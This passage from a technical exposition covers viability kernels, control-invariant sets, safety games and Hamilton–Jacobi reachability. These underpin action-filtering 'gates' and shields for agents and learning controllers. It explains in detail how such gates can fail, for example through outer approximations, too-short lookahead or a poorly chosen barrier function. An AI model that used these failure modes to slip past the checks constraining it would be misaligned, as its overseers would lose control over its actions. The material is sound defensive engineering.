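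The growth bound requires speeds to increase no more than linearly with the size of the state. Without it, a solution can grow to infinity in finite time. For example, the solution of x′ = x² that starts at 1 is 1/(1 − t), which stays positive but ceases to exist at t = 1, so it can't satisfy the rule "x ≥ 0" forever. This can't happen to a trajectory that stays in K if K is bounded. Finally, F has to be *upper semicontinuous*. Roughly, if a sequence of states approaches x and velocities available in them approach v, then v must be available at x.

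A gate for software that acts in discrete steps needs none of these assumptions, because the one-step test is enough. Aubin calls the discrete version of the theorem a tautology, whereas his proofs of the continuous version use much of functional analysis.

Replacing a continuous system with a discrete one can change the kernel drastically. Under x′ = rx(1 − x), a state between 0 and 1 stays in that range for any r ≥ 0. Under the similar-looking rule xₙ₊₁ = rxₙ(1 − xₙ) with r = 5, every number between about 0.28 and 0.72 goes above 1 in a single step. Numbers that land in this gap leave one step later, and so on. The kernel is therefore a Cantor set, which has infinitely many points but contains no interval, so no measurement of finite precision could confirm that a state is in it. This rule is the wrong approximation of the continuous system. Adding h times the continuous velocity to xₙ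 at each step, with h small enough, keeps the whole range from 0 to 1 in the kernel.

### The edge inside K

Part of the kernel's boundary usually lies on the boundary of K, where the system is about to break a rule. The rest runs through the interior of K, as the curve d = v²/2 does for the particle. The system obeys every rule on both sides of this interior part.

A system that crosses this edge outwards is in a dead end, so it can't come back without leaving K first. The particle's equation shows the same thing: m′ is never positive while the particle moves towards the wall, so no action can restore spare distance. More generally, at a point where the edge is smooth, let n be the direction that points straight out of the kernel. Under suitable continuity conditions,

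min n·v = 0, taken over the available velocities v

The minimum can't be positive, because at least one velocity must not point out of the kernel. If it were negative, the same action could move the system from a nearby dead end into the kernel, which is impossible. So the best available action only moves the system along the boundary. Aubin calls this kind of boundary *semi-permeable*.

He also uses the impossibility of return to characterise the kernel. A subset D of K is *isolated* if every trajectory that starts in K outside D leaves K without first reaching D. The viability kernel is the largest control-invariant subset of K, the smallest isolated one, and the only one that is both control-invariant and isolated. One can therefore check a proposed kernel by proving that it is control-invariant, and so contains no dead ends, and that it is isolated, and so leaves out no recoverable states.

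Where the edge lies depends on how quickly the controller can respond. In an example from Aubin and Frankowska's paper, consumption x must stay between 0 and b, and a price u slows its growth:

x′ = ax − u

If the price can jump, every level of consumption in K is recoverable, because it is enough to raise the price to ab when x reaches b. Now suppose the price can change at a rate of at most c. The price becomes part of the state, and an edge appears inside K. Starting from a price of zero, the last moment to begin raising it is when

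x = (c/a²)(1 − e^(−a²b/c))

Aubin and Frankowska call this a "last warning" threshold. With a = b = 1, it is 0.95 when c = 10, 0.63 when c = 1, and 0.20 when c = 0.2. At the slowest of these rates, the controller has to act when consumption is only a fifth of the limit. The price can stay at zero until consumption reaches the threshold, but then it must rise at its maximum rate until consumption levels off at b. Trajectories that change the control as slowly as the rules allow are called *heavy*, and they resemble the behavior of a gate that interferes as little as possible.

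A system that moves in discrete steps can cross the edge without landing on it. The cell-world car went from (9, 3), with six cells to spare, to (5, 4), one cell short. A gate that waits until the state is close to the edge may therefore act too late.

### Separate origins, different names

Several fields arrived at these ideas while working on different problems. The earliest related concept is probably Henri Poincaré's *shadow* of K, the set of points from which a differential equation carries the system out of K in finite time. Aubin notes that the shadow is exactly K minus its viability kernel. Nagumo's 1942 paper also dealt with equations that allow no choice of velocity.

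Control theory came to the subject partly through linear systems. Maggiore and colleagues trace the study of *controlled invariant sets* to work by Wonham and Morse and by Basile and Marro. According to Aubin, early control theorists worked with flat subspaces and later with smooth surfaces, because these gave them usable formulas. Such sets have no edge, so the question of what happens at an edge arose only with inequalities such as "speed at most 15".

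Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, studied how to keep an uncertain system within a specified region for a limited time. A year later, Bertsekas removed the time limit. He proposed specifying the permitted region directly, whereas engineers usually penalised deviations from a reference point. He called a region *infinitely reachable* if a controller could keep the system there for ever from at least one starting state, and *strongly reachable* if it could do so from every state in the region. He proved that an infinitely reachable region contains a largest strongly reachable subset. His controller had to succeed against every permitted disturbance, so this subset is the robust kernel, which is the same as the viability kernel when there are no disturbances.

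Viability theory grew out of economics and biology, where scarcity and survival impose constraints that are rarely smooth. Aubin and Cellina (1982) summarised its basic results in *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*. Blanchini (1999) surveyed the control side in *Set invariance in control*, published in *Automatica*.

Computer scientists describe the same problem as a *safety game*, in which a controller tries to avoid failure whatever its environment does. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the controller can succeed. Kresse and colleagues work with its complement, the *losing set*, from which an unsafe state is eventually unavoidable.

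| Source | Control-invariant set | Kernel | States outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aubin | viable set | viability kernel | shadow (dead ends only) |
| Maggiore and colleagues | weakly invariant set | viability kernel, maximal controlled invariant set | – |
| Bertsekas | strongly reachable set | largest strongly reachable subset | – |
| Kresse and colleagues | – | complement of the losing set | losing set (includes failures) |
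| Fraichard and Asama | – | complement of the inevitable collision states | inevitable collision states (includes collisions) |
| Dijkstra | – | safe states | unsafe states |

The word "strongly" can mislead because its meaning varies between papers. Bertsekas's strongly reachable set needs a controller to keep the system inside it, whereas Maggiore and colleagues call a set *strongly invariant* when every trajectory stays in it, so no controller is needed.

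## Computing the kernel

If a system has finitely many states, checking one step ahead and repeating the check until nothing changes is enough to compute the kernel. This avoids checking infinitely long trajectories one at a time, which is impossible.

### Elimination

Start with K and remove every state from which no action leads to a state in K. Some of the states that are left may have depended on the ones that have just gone, so do the same with the smaller set, and carry on until a round removes nothing. In symbols,

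K₀ = K

Kₙ₊₁ = {x in Kₙ : Φ(x) contains at least one state in Kₙ}

where Φ(x) is again the set of states that the available actions can lead to. Kₙ contains the states from which the system can stay in K for at least n more steps.

Elimination never removes a recoverable state. Every recoverable state has an action that leads to a recoverable state, so none of them can be the first removed. When the procedure stops, every remaining state has an action that leads to a remaining state, so the remaining states form a control-invariant set that contains the kernel. The kernel is the largest control-invariant subset of K, so the two sets are equal.

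With d from 0 to 15 and v from 0 to 4, the cell-world car has 80 states. The table gives the smallest d that remains after each round.

| Speed v | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| States removed | – | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

At speed 4, the best the driver can do is brake to 3, which uses three cells, so round 1 removes the states with d below 3. Braking from (3, 4) and (4, 4) leads to (0, 3) and (1, 3), which round 1 also removed, so round 2 removes (3, 4) and (4, 4). Round 3 removes only (5, 4), the state the driver reached earlier by accelerating once too often. In total, elimination removes 10 of the 80 states, and the smallest d left at each speed matches the formula v(v − 1)/2.

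A simple program re-examines every remaining state in every round, and there can be almost as many rounds as states. A faster program keeps a count, for each state, of the actions that still lead to a remaining state. When it removes a state, it goes through the transitions into that state and, for each one, lowers the count of the state where the transition starts by one. It then removes any state whose count has reached zero. This method follows each transition backwards at most once, so on a graph with n states and m transitions the running time is proportional to n + m. The car has at most 240 transitions.

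The size of the graph makes the kernel hard to compute. An agent whose state consists of 30 yes/no flags has about a billion possible states, and each further flag doubles that number.

The same procedure finds the winning region of a safety game. In such a game, the environment picks one of several possible next states after each action, so the procedure removes a state if, for every action, the environment can pick a next state outside the remaining set.

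Elimination can be limited to part of K. ReachECO, a procedure by Kresse and colleagues for repairing trained controllers, starts from the failures that a verifier finds. If no other action at the failing step helps, it goes back one time step and looks for an action that keeps the system safe for one step longer. It keeps going back until it finds one or reaches the starting states. Along the way, it records regions from which it has proved that no safe continuation exists.

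### When elimination does not end

With infinitely many states, elimination can go on for ever. Suppose a machine has drifted a distance x from its correct setting. The drift doubles at every step, and the controller can correct it by up to ½:

x' = 2x + u, with u between −½ and ½

Let K be the range from −1 to 1. A machine at ½ can stay there, because 2 × ½ − ½ = ½. From ½ + e, it can move no lower than ½ + 2e, so the excess keeps doubling until the machine leaves K. The kernel is therefore the range from −½ to ½. Elimination lowers the upper limit from 1 to ¾, then to ⅝, then to 9/16, but never reaches ½, so the remaining set always contains dead ends.

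Here the sets Kₙ at least converge to the kernel, so any state that is never removed is recoverable. Bertsekas's compactness condition guarantees this more generally. Without such a condition, the limit can be larger than the kernel. The room with infinitely many doors, for example, stays in every Kₙ because some corridor is always long enough to keep it there for another round. After infinitely many rounds, every corridor has been removed but the room remains, and removing it would take one more round.

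No algorithm can compute the kernel of every system. One example is a computer program with unlimited memory, where the state is everything in that memory and K contains the states in which the program has not yet halted. The only action is to run the next instruction. The starting state is recoverable exactly when the program runs for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for all programs. Kresse and colleagues cite a similar result from 1995 for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with switches between modes, as a thermostat does. Computing the losing set exactly is undecidable for sufficiently general classes of these systems.

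Dead ends are easier to confirm than recoverable states. If each state has finitely many actions, elimination removes each dead end after finitely many rounds. A recoverable state is never removed, but surviving a given number of rounds doesn't distinguish it from a dead end that will be removed later. Confirming that a state is recoverable requires finding a control-invariant set that contains it. For software, a designer can avoid undecidability by limiting counters and rounding clocks to whole seconds, which makes the number of states finite, though it may still be enormous.

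### The best achievable margin

Elimination gives a yes or no for each state. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, the main alternative in control engineering, gives a number. Let ℓ(x) be a safety margin, which is zero or more inside K and negative outside. For the cell-world car, the number of free cells d will do. The *value function* is

V(x) = the maximum, over all policies, of the minimum of ℓ along the trajectory from x

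V(x) is the highest minimum margin achievable from x over all future time. The kernel is the set of states with V(x) ≥ 0, at least when some policy achieves the maximum.

For the car, V = d − v(v − 1)/2, which is the number of cells left when it has stopped. This is 6 at (9, 3) and −1 at (5, 4), if the calculation allows the car to drive through the lorry. So the value function also shows how close a recoverable state is to the edge of the kernel, at least as measured by ℓ.

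The worst margin on a trajectory occurs either now or later. This gives a fixed-point equation, which *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) writes, in slightly different letters, as

V(x) = min{ℓ(x), maxᵤ V(f(x, u))}

To solve it, we start with V₀ = ℓ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Vₙ is then the largest worst-case margin achievable over the next n steps. It is non-negative exactly on Kₙ (again assuming the maximum exists), so the iteration performs the same elimination and also computes each state's margin.

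The starting point matters because the equation has other solutions. If ℓ never falls below −100, the function that equals −100 everywhere also satisfies the equation, and it would classify every state as lost. Sets have the same problem because the empty set is also control-invariant. For the related problem of reaching a target safely, *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) multiplies later margins by powers of a discount factor below 1. The equation then has a single solution, which is positive on the same set of states as before.

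In continuous time, the fixed-point equation becomes a partial differential equation:

min{ℓ(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + maxᵤ ∇V · f(x, u)} = 0

Here f gives velocities, and a solver works backwards from V = ℓ at a final time. The first term is zero where the worst margin is the current one. Where the second term is zero, the value stays constant along the best trajectory. V often has kinks where it has no derivative, so mathematicians use a generalised kind of solution called the *viscosity solution*. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) calls the set where V is non-negative the "maximal safe set", because no control signal prevents failure from any state outside it.

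Solvers often stop at a finite horizon and compute the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states from which failure within that horizon is inevitable. The tube omits states from which failure is inevitable but can be delayed past the horizon. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) therefore says that the states outside the tube form a control-invariant set only when the horizon is infinite.

### Putting the states on a grid

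A computer can't store a set or a value for every point of a continuous space. Saint-Pierre published the classical workaround in 1994. According to *VBOC* (2023), a paper about robot arms, his Viability Kernel Algorithm lays a grid over the state space and then shrinks the set of grid points step by step. This is elimination again, with short time steps replacing continuous time and each grid point representing the states around it.

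The second replacement needs care, because the state after a step usually lies between grid points. Programs usually allow some slack, counting a nearby grid point as the next state. Without slack, the program might find no successors and return an empty kernel. Suppose that for the drifting machine, the grid spacing and the slack are both h. The point ½ + h can at best move to ½ + 2h, which is within h of where it started, so the program keeps it. The computed kernel reaches from −(½ + h) to ½ + h and contains dead ends at both ends.

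A finer grid reduces the error, and under suitable conditions the computed kernels converge to the true one as the grid is refined. *A Convergent Approximation of the Pareto Optimal Set* (2012) relies on a convergence theorem that places three conditions on the discretised system. The first repeats assumptions of the viability theorem (upper semicontinuity, and convex, compact sets of successors). At a fixed resolution, however, Tabbara and colleagues warn that the computed kernel may be neither an inner nor an outer approximation, and standard Hamilton–Jacobi solvers have the same defect.

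Finer grids also take more memory and computation. With 100 points on each axis, a system with two state variables needs 10,000 cells, and one with six needs 10¹². Storing a four-byte number for each of those 10¹² cells takes four terabytes, and doubling the resolution on every axis multiplies that by 64. A common drone model has twelve variables, for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation, and would need 10²⁴ cells at 100 points per axis.

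The kernel is easier to compute if the system splits into independent parts. Suppose the six variables form three pairs, each with its own actions and rules and no effect on the others. The full kernel is then the product of three small kernels, which take 30,000 cells in total to compute. This method no longer works if even one rule links the pairs, such as "the total must not exceed 10".

Storing only the boundary of the kernel also takes much less memory than storing a grid. *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (2014) does this for linear systems, using N sample points. In n dimensions, the part of the volume error that depends on sampling shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/(n−1)), and no method that samples the boundary can do better by more than a constant factor. High dimensions still require many samples. By the paper's formula,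 matching the accuracy of 1,000 samples in three dimensions takes about 32 million in six.

### Which way the error goes

An approximation can miss recoverable states or include dead ends, but only the second error makes a gate unsafe. An *inner approximation* is a set contained in the kernel. A gate that keeps the system in such a set may reject harmless actions, but it never allows a step into a dead end. An *outer approximation* contains the kernel and usually some dead ends, and the crudest one is K itself. A gate that relies on an outer approximation can fail in the same way as a next-state check.

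Several natural shortcuts produce outer approximations. Stopping elimination early does so because every Kₙ contains the kernel. Using a finite horizon has the same effect, as does allowing slack in the system's favour, as with the drifting machine. If elimination stops only because the time budget has run out, a gate that relies on the result may accept states outside the kernel, even if every calculation was correct.

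Outer approximations are still useful to designers because any state outside one is unrecoverable. If the system's intended starting state lies outside, no controller can satisfy the constraints from there, and the designer can stop looking for one. The gap between an inner and an outer approximation also limits the error in either.

An inner approximation used by a gate should also be control-invariant. The set containing only (9, 3) is an inner approximation of the car's kernel, but every action leads out of it, so a gate that admitted only actions that stay in the set would reject them all.

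A grid computation can give an inner approximation if it counts the discretization error against the controller. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) does this by treating the difference between a state and its grid point as an opponent's move. It keeps a cell only if the car can cope with every such move, so the result applies to the whole cell. For the drifting machine, the computed range would shrink to ½ − h on each side. *Low-Complexity Quantized Switching Controllers using Approximate Bisimulation* (2012) builds a safety controller from a finite model of a continuous system, and the states in which that controller has an available action form an inner approximation of the kernel.

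Tabbara and colleagues compute both kinds of approximation at once. For each cell and action, they find every cell the system could end up in from any point in the original cell. They then run value iteration twice, once assuming the system ends up in the worst of those cells and once assuming the best. A cell is entirely inside the kernel if its worst-case value is positive, and entirely outside if its best-case value is zero or less, though the second conclusion requires a finite set of actions. The program splits the undecided cells and repeats the computation.

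Their results can be compared quantitatively with the exact kernel, even though nobody has computed it. The test system is a Dubins car, which moves at constant speed and can only steer. It has to avoid a disc and stay within a box. On a grid of 1,728,000 cells, the method proved that 973,616 were in the kernel and 464,032 were outside it. The kernel can't be larger than the remaining 1,263,968 cells, so the inner approximation covers at least 77% of its volume. As a check, the researchers simulated one random state from each of the 973,616 cells for 1,000 steps, and the margin never fell below the proven bound.

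### Building a set from the inside

One can also look directly for a control-invariant set of a convenient shape inside K, instead of shrinking K step by step. Any such set is part of the kernel, so a poor choice of shape leaves out more of the kernel but never includes a state from which the system must eventually leave K.

LaValle's particle example shows how much smaller the kernel can be than the safe set K. The particle moves between two walls, driven by a force u of magnitude at most 1, and its position x and velocity v must both stay between −5 and 5. When moving right, it can stop before hitting the wall if and only if x + v²/2 ≤ 5, and a symmetric condition applies when it moves left. The kernel has an area of 59.6 and K has an area of 100, so about two fifths of the safe states are not recoverable.

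Now let the controller imitate a spring, with u = −x/5. This never needs a force above 1, and the particle circles for ever on an ellipse. The largest such ellipse is

x²/25 + v²/5 = 1

It has an area of 35.1, or 59% of the kernel. A tilted ellipse with a more complex controller can cover about 73%. No ellipse can fill the kernel, because the kernel has corners.

In more dimensions, a computer has to search for the ellipsoid. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (Pordal, Sharifi and BaniAsad, 2026) does this for the orientation and rotation of a small drone, which take six variables. The ellipsoid is {z : zᵀPz ≤ 1} and the controller is u = Gz, where the matrices P and G are both unknown. Under Nagumo's condition, the velocity must not point outwards on the surface of the ellipsoid. This condition contains products of P and G, which make it hard to solve, but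 it becomes linear with the new unknowns Q = P⁻¹ and Y = GQ. Maximising the ellipsoid's volume is then a *semidefinite program*, a type of optimisation over matrices that standard software solves reliably.

Rotation isn't linear, so they also prove a bound on the linear model's error. Up to a tilt of 60°, the true motion differs from the model by at most 0.26 times the rotation speed, and the condition has to hold for every error within that bound. The method found an ellipsoid for all 120 combinations of limits on tilt and rotation speed that they tried. A cruder treatment of the error found one for only 35, and where both succeeded, the new ellipsoid was typically about 1.5 times as large. It is unknown how the new ellipsoids compare with the exact kernel. The proof also assumes that extra torque cancels a gyroscopic effect, but the torque limits in the program don't account for that extra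 torque.

Polygons, and *polytopes* in higher dimensions, can follow a kernel with corners more closely. In two dimensions, *Computing a guaranteed approximation of the viability kernel* (Monnet, Jaulin and Ninin, 2015) tests Nagumo's condition on each edge of a polygon. The method starts with a small polygon that passes and keeps enlarging it as long as it still passes.

*Sum-of-squares* methods allow curved shapes, described by a polynomial inequality p(x) ≥ 0. Control-invariance then follows if certain other polynomials are never negative. This is hard to check in general, but a polynomial that equals a sum of squares, such as x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1, can't be negative. Searching for such a sum is again a semidefinite program, and its size grows quickly with the degree. With ten variables, a polynomial of degree 4 requires a matrix with 66 rows, and one of degree 8 requires 1,001. Some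 polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares, so a failed search does not rule out control-invariance. The dynamics usually have to be polynomial as well.

Interval methods need no such assumption. They calculate with ranges that are certain to contain the true numbers, which takes care of rounding errors too. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin (2016), in *Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel*, apply them to a car with a weak engine on a hilly road with a cliff at each end. They first find small ellipses around points where the car can rest, and prove that it can stay in them. Then they divide the rest of K into boxes:

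- A box joins the inner set if one way of driving keeps the car on the road and takes it from anywhere in the box into the inner set.
- If every way of driving takes the car from the box to states already known to be lost, the box is lost too.
- The program cuts any other box in half and tries again.

For a system with two variables, the ellipses took 10 seconds and the boxes took 1 hour 23 minutes. Boxes on the edge of the kernel remain undecided no matter how small they get, so the program stops at a chosen precision. In their 2015 presentation, Monnet and colleagues say that their algorithms are not efficient above two dimensions.

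### How large the systems are

Recent methods that come with a proof have handled up to about six variables. Tabbara and colleagues, using a laptop, classified 94.3% of the state space for a four-variable model of a particle moving in a plane. With a five-variable model of a bicycle, their program ran out of memory at 11.5%. Both figures are for reaching a target safely, and the proof ignores small numerical errors in simulating each step. The drone ellipsoid that Pordal and colleagues found has six variables, but their method looks for only one simple shape.

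For larger systems, researchers now train neural networks to approximate the value function. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) handles systems with up to 13 variables. His training data come from a search that tries only extreme actions, such as full braking, which is enough to find the best action in the differential equation if velocities depend linearly on the action. In his main design, the network predicts a non-negative amount to subtract from the current margin, so the predicted safe set never overlaps an obstacle in the model, however inaccurate the network is. The set can still include dead ends, because the network may subtract too little.

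*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) reports how often a learned set is wrong for a drone described by ten variables and flying among spheres. The set covered between 79% and 99.5% of a reference safe set, and between 0.004% and 0.16% of the test flights ended in a collision. The other learned methods in the comparison did worse, but a proven control-invariant set, used with the right policy, would have had no collisions in the model.

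The highest-dimensional examples come from Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026). In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, they trained value functions for benchmark systems with up to 80 variables. They also trained one for a model racing car from observations with more than 16,000 numbers each. These numbers describe what the car senses, and the car's own state has far fewer variables.

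| Work | State variables | Method | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabbara and colleagues | 4 | bounds on a grid | yes, for 94.3% of the space |
| Tabbara and colleagues | 5 | bounds on a grid | yes, for 11.5% of the space |
| *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* | 5 | Hamilton–Jacobi equation on a grid | no, numerical solution |
| Pordal and colleagues | 6 | ellipsoid | yes, but of unknown size relative to the kernel |
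| *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* | 10 | neural network | no, tested in simulation |
| Derajić | up to 13 | neural network | no, except that the set avoids modelled obstacles |
| Feng and colleagues | up to 80 | neural network | no, tested in simulation and on a model car |

Some researchers are trying to close the gap by checking a network after training. *From Global to Local* (2026) certifies parts of a learned safe set probabilistically. The system uses the learned policy inside those parts and a model-based fallback controller elsewhere. A probabilistic certificate is weaker than a proof because it leaves a small chance of error.

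## What a gate must check at each step

Suppose a designer has found a control-invariant set S inside K. It could be the whole kernel, an ellipse or a collection of boxes. A gate can turn S into a guarantee for all time by checking one step:

admit action u in state x if and only if f(x, u) is in S

If the system starts in S, it never leaves K, and the gate always has an action to admit.

To prove this, suppose the current state is in S. Because S is control-invariant, at least one action leads to a state in S, so the gate has an action to admit. Every action it admits leads to a state in S, so the same argument applies, by induction, at every later step. S lies inside K, so the system never breaks a rule.

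The proof relies on S being inside K, which prevents violations, and on S being control-invariant, which prevents the gate from running out of actions. The next-state check uses K itself, which may not be control-invariant.

The proof doesn't depend on who proposes the actions, so the result holds even if the proposer is trying to cause a crash. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) proves a version for discrete systems and points out that such a gate protects a learning agent both during and after training. The gate needs no memory and no prediction beyond the next state, because the computation of S already accounts for later states.

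### Why no sound gate can leave the kernel

No gate, even one with a memory, can let the system leave the kernel for a while and still guarantee safety. Suppose a gate keeps the system in K whatever anyone proposes, and always has an action to admit. Let R be the set of states the system can reach through admitted actions. R is inside K. After any sequence of admitted actions, the gate admits at least one more, which leads to a state in R. So R is control-invariant. The kernel contains every control-invariant subset of K, so it contains R.

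Every action that such a gate admits therefore leads to a state in the kernel, so a gate with S equal to the kernel would admit it too. This makes the kernel gate the most permissive one possible, since admitting any other action would let the system enter a state from which no later actions can keep it safe.

A gate can be sound without computing the kernel. For example, a gate that just caps the cell-world car's speed at 1 is sound. But it blocks many harmless actions, as does any gate whose S is much smaller than the kernel.

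A most permissive gate exists because the rules only require the system to stay in K. If a drone must also deliver its parcel eventually, with no deadline, no gate is most permissive. A gate can let the drone loiter for any fixed number of steps, but not forever, so another gate can always allow more. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) therefore states the result only for cases where a most permissive strategy exists.

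### The gate in the car

Let S be the kernel, and suppose the driver of the cell-world car proposes acceleration at every step. Starting from (15, 0), the gate admits three accelerations, which bring the car to (9, 3). After that, it rejects every proposal and substitutes the closest admissible action. In the table, a tick marks each next state that is in the kernel.

| State | Accelerate | Hold speed | Brake | What the gate does |
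|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 3) | (5, 4) ✗ | (6, 3) ✓ | (7, 2) ✓ | holds |
| (6, 3) | (2, 4) ✗ | (3, 3) ✓ | (4, 2) ✓ | holds |
| (3, 3) | (−1, 4) ✗ | (0, 3) ✗ | (1, 2) ✓ | brakes |
| (1, 2) | (−2, 3) ✗ | (−1, 2) ✗ | (0, 1) ✓ | brakes |
| (0, 1) | (−2, 2) ✗ | (−1, 1) ✗ | (0, 0) ✓ | brakes |
| (0, 0) | (−1, 1) ✗ | (0, 0) ✓ | (0, 0) ✓ | holds |

The car stops right behind the lorry. From (3, 3) onwards it needs every remaining cell to stop, so it would crash if the brakes slipped once. The most permissive gate leaves no margin, which is risky unless f is exactly right.

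One way to measure the reserve is to count the admissible actions. There are two at (9, 3) and one at (3, 3). In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a bonus for keeping their choices varied. The agents tended to avoid states with few admissible actions, even when this meant a longer route, and they coped better when noise altered their actions.

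Unlike the cell world, a real system keeps moving between steps. A drone that flies three metres per step could start on one side of a thin wall and finish on the other, with both positions in K. The gate therefore has to check the path as well as the state at the end of it. In ReachECO, Kresse and colleagues count an action as safe for one step only if the whole path avoids the unsafe states and ends outside the states already known to be lost.

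### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

A gate without a control-invariant set could instead admit a proposed action if the system can stay in K for n steps afterward. This is the same as checking that the next state is in Kₙ, the set that remains after n rounds of elimination.

The car with speeds up to 4 has ten dead ends. A next-state check, which is a lookahead of zero, misses all of them. One step of lookahead misses four, and two steps miss only (5, 4), the state reached by the fourth acceleration. Three steps detect all ten. Repeating a two-step lookahead at every step doesn't help, because by the time the crash is close enough to detect, no action can avoid it.

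A lookahead is long enough if it exceeds the longest time the system can stay in K after entering a dead end. With finitely many states, this time is always finite. While it stays in K, a system in a dead end can't return to the kernel or repeat a state, because either would make the dead end recoverable. It therefore visits each dead end at most once, so a lookahead equal to the number of dead ends is always sufficient. This bound is ten for the car, though three would be enough, and it could be close to a billion for an agent with 30 yes/no flags.

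A gate needs a long lookahead to catch slow failures. When the administrator gives up the only account that can renew a certificate, nothing breaks for 30 days. A gate that takes one step per second would have to check about 2.6 million steps ahead to detect the problem.

In some systems, no finite lookahead is enough. The drifting machine is an example, because no finite number of elimination rounds removes all its dead ends.

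A short lookahead is sound if the predicted path must end in a set already known to be control-invariant. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) calls this a *predictive safety filter*. The filter searches for a plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one, and which obeys the constraints for T steps and ends in a small "terminal" set. At the next step, the filter can always form a new full-length plan by taking the rest of the old one and adding an action that keeps the system in the terminal set.

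For the car, the terminal set could contain all safe states with speed 0 or 1, since the driver can always stop from there without using another cell. With one step of planning after the proposed action, the gate would never let the car exceed speed 2, because a faster car couldn't slow to 1 in that step. With two steps, the cap would be 3. Adding the terminal set therefore makes a gate with a short horizon too strict instead of too permissive.

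When the controller is fixed, a finite computation can also guarantee safety for all time. Kresse and colleagues calculate boxes that contain every state the system could reach after each step. If the boxes for step k + 1 lie entirely within those for step k, no later step can reach a state outside the step k boxes. The verifier can then certify the controller for all time, provided no path so far has touched an unsafe state. If this containment never occurs, the certificate covers only the steps that the verifier has examined.

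### Barrier conditions

Control engineers often describe S by a function h that is zero or more inside the set and negative outside. The gate then admits an action if

h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − c) h(x)

where c is a constant above 0 and at most 1. This is the *discrete barrier condition*. Schoellig and colleagues give a more general version, in which the permitted decrease can be any suitable function of h(x) rather than a fixed fraction of it.

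If h(x) is at least 0, so is the right-hand side, and the system stays in S. When c = 1, the condition only requires the next state to be in S, as in the theorem. Smaller values of c also limit how fast the system may approach the edge, since each step can use at most a fraction c of the remaining margin. After n steps, at least (1 − c)ⁿ of the original margin is left.

The condition guarantees safety only if every state in S has an action that satisfies it. For the car, h = d − v(v − 1)/2 works for any c, because braking leaves this margin unchanged. At (9, 3) the margin is 6. Holding speed reduces it to 3, so the gate admits that action when c = ½ but not when c = ¼, because the margin must then be at least 4.5. For both values of c, the gate admits braking and rejects acceleration.

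Using the distance to the hazard as h fails when c = ½, as the table shows, even though this distance is zero or more in exactly the safe states and a sensor can measure it directly.

| Choice of h | Value at (9, 3) | Required next value | Accelerate | Hold | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d − v(v − 1)/2 | 6 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 6 |
| d | 9 | 4.5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

When h is the distance, the gate allows the fatal acceleration to (5, 4). From there, it requires the next step to leave a distance of at least 2.5, but even braking leaves only 2. The gate therefore rejects every action, and the car crashes whichever one it takes. Both rows use the same inequality, but the set of states with d ≥ 0 is just K, which isn't control-invariant.

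Reducing c can hide this mistake. The distance falls by the new speed v′ at each step, so the condition with h = d amounts to v′ ≤ cd. With c = ¼, the gate permits a speed of 4 only if there are at least 16 free cells. A car that never exceeds speed 4 can always brake fast enough to keep obeying this rule, so tests at low speed would never reveal the problem. At speed 5 the rule can fail. From (20, 4) the gate admits acceleration to (15, 5). The next speed must then be at most 3.75, but the driver can't get below 4. The gate therefore has no action it can admit, even though the car still has 15 cells and needs only ten to stop.

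In continuous time, the distance changes at a rate of −v, and the pedals can't change v instantly. A condition on that rate therefore doesn't restrict what the driver can do at that moment. The condition can restrict how the driver uses the pedals only if the function h includes the speed.

A filter based on a barrier function usually replaces a rejected proposal with the closest action that passes. Schoellig and colleagues note that if time is continuous and velocities depend linearly on the action, finding that action is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation that computers solve quickly and reliably. A value function from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can also serve as h. It takes a lot of computation to produce but gives approximately the largest possible S. A hand-made barrier function avoids that computation, but it usually gives a smaller set and is generally hard to find for a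 nonlinear system. Either kind takes little computation to evaluate once it exists.

### Blocking is an action too

Suppose the driver proposes to accelerate at (3, 3) and the gate blocks this. The car keeps moving while the driver thinks of another action. If "blocking" means leaving the pedals alone, the car holds its speed and goes to (0, 3), which is a dead end, so the gate causes a crash by blocking a bad action.

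Refusing an action also leads to a next state, so the gate has to check that state too. Let w stand for "do nothing for one step". If f(x, w) is in S for every x in S, the gate can refuse any action. Dijkstra's banker meets this condition, but a gate for an agent with a report due at noon doesn't, so it needs a replacement action before the step ends.

The theorem guarantees that a replacement exists, but the gate has to find one. If there are only a handful of actions, it can try them all. If the range of actions is large or continuous, it can solve an optimisation problem, as barrier filters do, or store one good action for every state in S. The theorem also doesn't determine which admissible action is best. Holding speed at (9, 3) is closer to what the driver wants, but braking leaves more room. A gate that always brakes is just as safe but may keep the car from reaching its destination.

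### Shields

Computer scientists have developed the same kind of gate for discrete systems, called a *shield*. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) credits Bloem and colleagues with introducing the shield in 2015, and says that Könighofer, Alshiekh and others used the same construction in later work.

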